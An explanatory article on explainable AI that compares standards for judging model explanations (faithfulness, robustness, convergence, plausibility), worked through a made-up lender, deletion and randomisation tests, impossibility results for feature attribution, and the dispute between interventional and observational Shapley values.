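# Faithfulness, robustness and plausibility: competing standards for explanations of machine-learning models

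## What a model explanation explains, and the standards it is judged by

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that studies why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. A trained model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until the function fits a set of past examples. Each example pairs features, which are input variables such as income or blood glucose, with a target. The target is the real outcome that the developers want to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Given the features of a new case, the model returns an output, such as a probability of default or simply "refuse". The output can differ from the target. For example, a borrower with a predicted default risk of 80% may still repay the whole loan.

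People can read some models directly, but not a neural network of several million numbers or an average over hundreds of decision trees. Researchers call such models black boxes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mention dozens of new methods in a decade for just one kind of explanation. Ways of grading explanations have multiplied too. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed a metric of explanation quality or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups and noted that few have a clear threshold for what counts as good.

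### How explanations are made

A model is easiest to explain when it is simple enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Three rules about age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system widely used in the United States that needs more than 130 factors. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later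 tests cast doubt on this.

Black-box models need a separate procedure to explain them. For image classifiers, the usual one is a gradient map, also called a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of the score for one class ("dog", say) with respect to every pixel, which needs only a single backward pass through the network. They then display the sizes of those derivatives as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

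LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a local surrogate, a simple model that has to match the black box only near one input. It deletes random parts of that input, such as words from a text or patches from a picture, and runs the black box on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP starts from the gap between the model's average output and its output for the case at hand. It divides that gap among the features by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among players. Gradient maps, LIME and SHAP all produce one number per feature, a result called a feature attribution.

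A counterfactual explanation instead states what change to the input would have changed the output. Methods for producing one search for a small change that has this effect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Several counterfactuals can hold for the same refusal, and finding them does not require understanding how the model works internally.

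Finally, a language model can write its own account of an answer when a user asks for one. It generates that account in the same way as any other text, and the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the account is unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Such accounts still carry some information, and those from larger models carry more. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The study's measure of whether the edits worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

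### One refusal, four questions

All of these procedures produce what people call explanations, but they do not explain the same thing. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Leif Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, sorts explananda using a chain in which people measure part of the world to get data, a computer fits a model to the data, and the model turns new data into outputs. An explanation may cover part or all of this chain. Hancox-Li lists four explananda, without claiming that the list is complete: how the model behaves near one input, how the whole model turns inputs into outputs, what change to an input would alter the output, and how the model captures real patterns.

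A made-up lender shows how much the four can differ. Its model adds two points for every £1,000 of annual income and four points for every year at the current address. Applicants who earn less than £35,000 also lose one point for every £1,000 of debt. The lender approves anyone with 94 points or more. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and moved house a year ago. The applicant scores 60 + 4 − 20 = 44 points, is refused, and asks why.

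If the question is how the model behaves near this input, the answer is a set of local effects. For applicants similar to this one, another £1,000 of income adds two points, another year at the address adds four, and another £1,000 of debt subtracts one. LIME estimates effects of this kind.

An account of the whole model has to include the cut-off at £35,000. The local answer leaves it out, so anyone who generalised from that answer would wrongly conclude that debt hurts every applicant.

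What change would have altered the output? An income of £45,000 would have been enough, because debt then stops counting and the score becomes 90 + 4 = 94. Another twelve and a half years at the same address would also have been enough. Clearing the entire debt would not, since that brings the score only to 64. The local answer correctly listed debt as a factor against the applicant, but an applicant who took it as advice and paid off the £20,000 would be refused again.

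The last explanandum is a real pattern, a term Hancox-Li takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It means a regularity in the data or the world that exists regardless of which model a developer fits. The lender's scoring rule cannot establish whether people who stay at one address really repay more reliably. Long residence may be a proxy for steady work, and a second model that used years in the current job instead of years at the address might predict repayment equally well. Finding out would require examining the data, rival models and perhaps borrowers themselves. In Hancox-Li's scheme, an answer to this question covers the whole chain.

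Writers disagree about whether this last question belongs to explainable AI at all. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), a philosophical paper, accepts structures in the input data, alongside the model, as something to be explained. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that the methods explain the model by default, while users often believe they have learned something about the world.

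### The standards

The vocabulary for judging explanations is inconsistent. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that researchers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. Four properties matter most for what follows, and an explanation can have any one of them without the other three.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what a model does or how it computes its outputs. These are different, because a description can match the outputs but misdescribe the computation. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Where race is correlated with both, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions while citing a feature the model doesn't use. An explanation can also be faithful without being robust or plausible. An accurate explanation of the made-up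 lender's model counts debt against an applicant earning £34,990 but omits it for one earning £35,010. The explanation changes abruptly with a small difference in income, other equally accurate models may have no such cut-off, and a loan officer would find it absurd.

An explanation method has input robustness if it gives similar explanations for slightly different inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ask for this in particular when the small change in input barely changes the model's prediction. The standard applies only to explanations of single outputs, since an explanation of the whole model does not vary with the input. Robustness is easy to achieve on its own. A program that tells every applicant that their surname is too long is perfectly robust, but it describes nothing in the model, agrees with no other method and convinces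 nobody.

Convergence is agreement on one explanation among different explanation methods, or among different models of equal accuracy. Hancox-Li also calls this "robustness" in the paper's title, but it is different from the property that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured. Hancox-Li values convergence because agreement between partly independent methods or models is evidence of a real pattern. However, methods can also agree on a wrong explanation. For example, three tools that build surrogate models from the same small, unrepresentative sample of applicants could all attribute a refusal to surname length, which the model does not use and no applicant would believe was the reason. All three could then give a different explanation when a £10 change in income causes a new sample to be drawn.

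Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they expect. Jacovi and Goldberg point to text generators that learn from explanations written by humans. Such a generator might write a courteous letter for a lender citing "insufficient savings", even though the lender's model has no savings feature. The stated reason might also change if the applicant earned £10 more, and it might have no support from any other explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it beside a prediction of re-offending and takes it for the model's real reasoning. People can also make the opposite error and reject a faithful explanation because it looks implausible. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that a strange-looking heatmap can come from a bad explanation method or from a bad model, and a person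 looking at the picture cannot tell which.

Researchers have put more effort into some of these standards than others. Of the 41 groups of metrics in the same review, 18 directly measure faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, and 12 measure plausibility. The review recognises five other desirable properties: brevity, coverage, the amount of computation needed, similar explanations for similar cases, and the same explanation on repeated runs. None of the seven properties concerns whether the explanation reflects a real pattern in the world.

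### Who wants which explanation

Hancox-Li traces the lack of agreement on standards partly to a lack of clarity about the explanandum, the thing an explanation is supposed to explain. This suggests that disputes over whether an explanation should be faithful, robust, convergent or plausible often come from an unstated difference about the explanandum. If so, such disputes should shrink once both sides name their explanandum, which can be checked.

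People can agree on how a classifier works and still disagree about what an explanation of it should include, because they want the explanation for different purposes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, which matters in some images but not in others. They think the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels if its purpose is to trace the output exactly back to the input, as in debugging. If the purpose is to understand the thing in the pictures as well as the classifier, they think the explanation should leave out unstable influences and may even need to be more robust than the model.

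Developers mostly want to know about the model. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. In the LIME paper, for example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME traced one prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it was implausible. The pattern was real in the dataset but of no use outside it, so the phrase "the data or the world" groups together two things that can differ. A developer who wants to improve the model has to care about that difference, which is why Hancox-Li counts model improvement, but not checking the model's arithmetic, among the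 tasks that call for real patterns.

Wachter and colleagues name three aims of people affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The third aim requires a counterfactual about the model now in use. If that counterfactual is wrong, an applicant might pay off a debt and still be denied credit. Contesting a decision may require more. Hancox-Li argues that a person who asks why a bank denied them credit will hear the explanation as a justification, and people expect justifications to rest on facts about borrowers rather than on the quirks of one model among many.

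American credit rules require a lender that turns an applicant down to state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation calls for reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a demand for faithfulness. In 2022 the federal consumer-finance regulator confirmed that the duty to give reasons covers complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains in force. The notices are meant to deter discrimination, by making lenders disclose the real grounds of a decision, and to help applicants do better next time. These two purposes call for explanations of different things, and a notice that listed debt as a reason could serve the first purpose without serving the second.

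Scientists are the clearest example of people who use explanations of a model to learn about the world. Someone studying a model of protein interactions, for instance, is using it to find leads about proteins. Subhash and colleagues suggest that such a reader will accept a long explanation with some false positives, which they can rule out using domain knowledge, more readily than one that omits a real effect. A loan applicant would prefer a short explanation with few false positives, even if it omits a real effect.

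Karimi (2026), in *Position*, instead blames the field's disagreements on the lack of a causal model of the system in question, and holds that questions about data, models and decisions are all causal questions. This is partly compatible with Hancox-Li's diagnosis, since a causal question also needs a stated subject, but Karimi recommends a different remedy. Shanklin and colleagues raise a more direct difficulty for that diagnosis. Even when people agree to explain one output of one model and to judge explanations by faithfulness, a test that deletes the features an explanation picks out and a test that keeps only those features can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They hold that calling an explanation "accurate" does not settle whether it claimed that the output depends on these features or that these features are enough to produce it.

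## Faithfulness to the model and how it is tested

Faithfulness depends on the model, not on the people who read the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparison with human-written reference explanations, because these record what a model ought to rely on, while a faithful explanation of a mistake must show what the model actually relied on.

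An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer.

That leaves the model's own behaviour as evidence, and tests that use it rest on assumptions. Some tests assume that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so they treat a surrogate as faithful if it reproduces the model's outputs. This assumption can fail, as it does for Rudin's imagined surrogate, which uses race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses age and criminal history. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly whenever similar inputs get similar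 outputs. This is false of the made-up lender's model for applicants with small debts, because crossing the £35,000 cut-off barely changes their score but removes debt from the calculation. Tests of feature attributions usually assume that features contribute independently, which is also false of the lender's model because the effect of debt depends on income.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that researchers should not aim for a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simplifies, so researchers who look for an input where it is wrong will find one, as Jacovi and Goldberg saw happening to one method after another in 2020. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The lender's local explanation does well by that standard, since it is exactly right for everyone who earns less than £35,000.

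### Deleting features

A feature attribution implies that some features mattered more than others. The most common test of this deletes the features with the highest attributions or replaces them with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how far the score for the original output falls. DeYoung and colleagues, who worked on text classifiers, named two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after deleting the words the explanation selected, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other words, and a small fall is better because it means the selected words were enough to support the output. Other versions delete or restore features one by one in order of importance and average the scores at each step.

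Deletion tests can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so a test that removes one feature at a time would suggest that neither mattered, although the applicant would be refused if both were removed.

### Predicting the size of the change

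Deletion tests mostly use the order of the attributions and ignore their sizes. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the numbers themselves. It treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will move:

Infidelity = E[ ( I · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here f is the model, x is the input and Φ is the list of attributions. I is a random perturbation, a list of the amounts the tester subtracts from each feature. The product I · Φ multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the predicted change in the model's output. The second term is the actual change. E is the average over the perturbations the tester chose to consider, and a lower result is better.

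The made-up lender's refused applicant earned £30,000, and the local explanation gave income two points for every £1,000. If the tester raises income by £1,000, the explanation correctly predicts a gain of two points. If the tester raises it by £10,000, the explanation predicts a gain of 20, but the score rises by 40 because debt stops counting once income passes £35,000. The squared errors are 0 and 400, so a tester who used the two perturbations equally often would report an infidelity of 200. A tester who used only the larger one would report an infidelity of zero for an explanation that gave income four points per £1,000, even though that explanation is wrong for any small raise.

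Infidelity is therefore a family of tests, and which explanation scores best depends on the choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues proved this for several well-known methods. If the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best possible explanation is the gradient. If they set one whole feature to zero, the best is occlusion, which reports the effect of removing each feature separately. With a certain random choice of groups of features, Shapley values are best. Yeh and colleagues also found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs can lower its infidelity.

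### Scrambling the model

A third kind of test checks whether an explanation depends at all on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. They worked back layer by layer from the output, computing a new saliency map at each stage. Once every layer has been randomized, nothing the network learned remains, so a map that has stayed the same cannot be showing any of it.

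Gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which traces a class score back to the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced the same map however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps, failed in the same way.

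In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing that would help it classify a new image, yet the guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. The maps that failed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model. People may have found these maps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

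The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. This method adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute size still resembled the original. When the ranking also reflected whether each pixel counted for or against the class, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began.

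Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, and a failure may be due as much to the images as to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained more than one object, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered for each model, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. On this evidence, the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer either method.

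Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a language model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit, called a latent, represents something the model has learned to recognise. They usually have a second language model describe the kind of text that activates a latent, then score the description by how well it lets a language model identify such text.

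Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, although the gap was wider for small models. A control that fed the model fresh noise in place of each word scored close to chance, so the scoring could detect a complete absence of structure.

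In the 2018 result, guided backpropagation gave the same explanation for trained and random networks. Here the explanations differed, but the quality score did not reflect the difference. Latents from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words), while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network still does something simple, such as passing on the structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder may describe this faithfully. In that case, a high score is not evidence that a latent shows what the model has learned.

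In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the explanation itself. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test that used latents to edit a language model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

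### Why the scores disagree

Deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a sentence without its key words or a photograph with grey holes in it. The score may fall because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the deleted information. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. A procedure called ROAR avoids the strange inputs by removing the features and retraining the model without them, but this tests a new model rather than the original. Some features, called suppressor variables, are unrelated to the target by themselves but help the model cancel noise. Even a perfect deletion test would count them as important, because the output depends on them.

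Different tests also favour different methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest on one metric is often ranked lowest on another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts would remain even if every measurement were exact. They use a model that has four features and gives a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. Explanation A lists these four numbers, while B and C list others.

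| Explanation | Its two top features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. C does best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the model's score by two points and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by one, but removing both lowers it by 19. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims about which features matter, and infidelity tests a third claim, that the attributions predict changes in the score. Testers have to decide which claim an explanation makes before they can learn much from any test result.

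Checking an explanation against a known correct answer would be a more direct test of faithfulness, but testers of real models do not have one. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without it, most metrics give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another. Korznikov and colleagues show that a method can score well and still miss most of what it is meant to find. They built artificial data from 3,200 known components, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, normally a good result, but three found only 7–9% of the components and the best found 43%.

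### What an attribution leaves open

Some of the most widely used methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have a problem that better testing cannot remove. Both are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. The baseline may be one reference input or an average over many. For a model f with a single feature z, completeness determines the attribution. If the input is z = 5 and the baseline is z = 0, the attribution is f(5) − f(0), regardless of how f behaves between those points or just beyond them.

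| Model f(z) | Attribution of z at z = 5 | Effect of raising z slightly |
|---|---|---|
| z/5 | 1 | output rises |
| z/4 up to z = 4, then constant at 1 | 1 | none |
| z/2 up to z = 4, then 6 − z | 1 | output falls |
| z − 4 | 5 | output rises |
| the distance between z and 4 | −3 | output rises |

The first three models have the same attribution, but each behaves differently near the input. The last two are identical for every z above 4, yet their attributions have opposite signs. Anyone who raised z because of the "+1", or lowered it because of the "−3", would get the intended result only by chance.

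*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is true in general for methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. In the theorem, a user looks at the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true, each in the worst case among all the models that fit the true hypothesis. Specificity can never exceed 1 − sensitivity, so the user does no better than someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin.

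The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to continue any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and attributions for them are reliable.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on eight standard datasets. They used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to judge whether raising a feature's value would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

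None of this makes the attributions false. In the table above, the output at z = 5 is one point higher than at the baseline in each of the first three models. The mistake is to treat that fact as an answer to a question about nearby inputs, such as what an applicant should change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model many times on nearby inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to show with over 90% reliability whether any of ten pixels affects the output, if the output cannot change too steeply.

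That condition matters for other methods too. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) start from what a user knows before receiving an explanation, which is the model's output for one input and perhaps the type of model. Many functions are compatible with that knowledge, and they allow various patterns of approvals and refusals for a random sample of other applicants. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the choice of sample, it rules out at least one of these patterns.

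Common methods fail even this weak requirement when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function. SHAP and anchors (rules such as "income above £40,000" that hold an output fixed for most inputs they cover) are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. In these cases, explanations for any finite number of inputs are still uninformative. All four methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense. For example, a gradient gives the slope at one point, and a user who knows a limit on how fast the slope can change can work out how far from that point the gradient remains a fair guide. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying such facts about the model along with the explanation.

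### Checks that an explanation could fail

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a method that tests whether the features an explanation names help to predict the model's output. For each case, AXE takes the few features with the largest attributions, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the original case. The score is the proportion of correct predictions. AXE never alters an input, so it avoids the strange cases that deleting features creates.

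In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use AXE to detect fairwashing, a deliberate deception. A developer can build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Those tools then give harmless reasons for the model's decisions, and a test based on similar artificial inputs rates these explanations as good. AXE detected the deception every time in their experiments.

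AXE ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative, so an explanation in which high income hurts an applicant would score as well as one in which it helps. It also uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so it tests whether the features in an explanation predict the output, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on them. An explanation that includes race could therefore score well for the same reason as Rudin's surrogate, even though the model does not use race.

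In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld make a similar complaint about a new way of explaining language models. Natural language autoencoders, built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and introduced by the AI company Anthropic, use one copy of a language model to turn its internal activity into a few phrases of English. A second copy turns the English back into activity, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that a close match shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the right activity, much as a catalogue number picks out a book without describing its contents. A false description could pass, so the check does not test whether the description is true.

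Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They proposed that the model first works out the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. To test this, they suppressed the internal component associated with Texas and put in one associated with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer should not have changed in that way.

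Even this check has limits. The component belonged to a more readable stand-in for the language model, although the researchers observed the effect in the original. An intervention can also confirm that a state affects the output without establishing what kind of state it is. In work on natural language autoencoders, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's state and used the change to steer the model, which then ended a line of verse with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal link, but doubt that they can establish whether a state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since steering would affect all of these in the same way.

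### The model as its own explanation

If every simplification loses something, the only perfectly faithful explanation would seem to be the model itself, and faithfulness would be a useless standard for any model too large to read. This argument has some merit. Subhash and colleagues note that describing accurately how a model decides often conflicts with keeping the explanation easy to follow, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as inherently simplified approximations.

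But the objection assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. Shanklin and colleagues point out that accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim, and a claim can be narrow. The explanation "Another £1,000 of income would add two points to this applicant's score" is exactly true of the made-up lender. It is perfectly faithful because it claims so little, leaving out debt, residence and other applicants.

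Simplifying an explanation can therefore narrow its scope as well as reduce its accuracy. The lender's local explanation can cover every applicant if it adds one clause about the £35,000 cut-off, and it then describes the whole model in two sentences. A neural network has no such short and complete explanation. Its developers can make narrow claims that are exactly right or broad claims that are approximately right, and the results of Günther and colleagues imply that a narrow claim will reveal little about other inputs unless the user also knows that the network behaves simply. Jacovi and Goldberg ask how much faithfulness is enough, and the answer depends on how the explanation will be used. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a £1,000 raise needs only the narrow claim, while an auditor looking for discrimination across all applicants needs a broad one and has to know how often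 it is wrong.

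## Shapley values that follow the model and Shapley values that follow the data

SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide the gap between a model's average output and its output for one case among the features. This requires first deciding what the model outputs when some features are unknown. Researchers have two main answers, which can give different attributions for the same output of the same model, and they have argued since 2019 about which is right.

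### The formula and the value function

To calculate Shapley values, suppose that players join a team one at a time, and that each contributes the amount by which the team's earnings rise when they join. That amount depends on who has joined already, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. For feature i in a model with n features, the result is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

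The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The function v is called the value function. In a game, v(S) is what the players in S would earn without the others. In an explanation, it is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in S are known.

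The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that has four properties. The amounts add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal amounts, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and the amounts for two games combined are the sums of the amounts for each. This uniqueness is a large part of the case for SHAP. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that it applies to the value function v, not to the model itself. A trained model cannot run with a feature such as income left blank, so someone has to choose how to fill it in, and each choice defines a v with its own unique Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in this kind of explanation.

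Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown features with those of a random case from the data, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Here x_S stands for the known values, R for the remaining features, and X_R for the values of those features in the random case. Observational Shapley values average the model's output only over cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

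Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. The interventional rule fills in the weights of people of every height, while the observational rule fills in the weights of people who are two metres tall. The rules agree whenever the features are independent. Many papers call the two rules marginal and conditional, or off-manifold and on-manifold, where the manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

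### One case by hand

For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first feature and ignores the second. In the data, both features have a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. For the input to be explained, (1, 1), the model's output is 1. Its average output is 0, so the two features' Shapley values must add up to 1.

Under both rules, the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when x₁ is known, whether or not x₂ is also known. The rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional rule then averages x₁ over all cases, which gives 0. The observational rule averages x₁ over only the cases where x₂ = 1, which gives 0.8 because the correlation is 0.8.

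| Order in which the features become known | Interventional: x₁ | Interventional: x₂ | Observational: x₁ | Observational: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model never uses x₂, but the feature's Shapley value is either 0 or 0.4, which is 40% of the total. Both values are calculated correctly. The interventional value is 0 because changing x₂ doesn't change the model's output, while the observational value is 0.4 because knowing only x₂ lets someone guess the output much better than knowing nothing.

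### The argument that an unused feature must get zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the question as causal. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's income, from the number that someone enters into the program. Real features influence one another and share causes, but anyone can change the income entered and leave the other entries alone. The output depends only on the entries, so to find out what caused it, one should set some entries, let the others vary as they usually do, and average the results. This is the interventional rule, and it requires no knowledge of how the real features affect each other.

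When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined it by the observational rule but approximated it with the interventional rule, which was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to approximate the observational rule more closely. Janzing and colleagues argued that these attempts made SHAP worse, because the interventional rule should have been the definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view from an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a zero attribution for any feature that can never change the model's output. They trained a linear model to predict how diabetes would progress in 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten available features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The observational values for the other seven were still non-zero. In a fairness audit, a result like this could convince people that a model used a feature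 its developers had deliberately kept out.

The observational rule also needs cases that match the known values, and continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If every value in the input is unique in the data, the first feature to become known identifies the case and receives the whole total. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Sex, which the model ignored, received exactly the same attribution as body mass index. Analysts can avoid this by counting near matches as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

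### The objection to impossible inputs

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead want v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's output given the known features. Under the usual squared error, the best estimate is the observational average. On this view, the interventional rule is a shortcut that works when features are independent, which is rare.

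Both camps ran simulations, but each measured accuracy against its own definition of the correct answer, so the results settle less than they seem to. Aas and colleagues tested a model with ten features that had skewed distributions, and measured error as the distance from the exact observational values. The average error was 1.182 for the standard interventional method and 0.199 for their best alternative. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and found the interventional values more accurate. Their correct answer was each coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional formula for a linear model.

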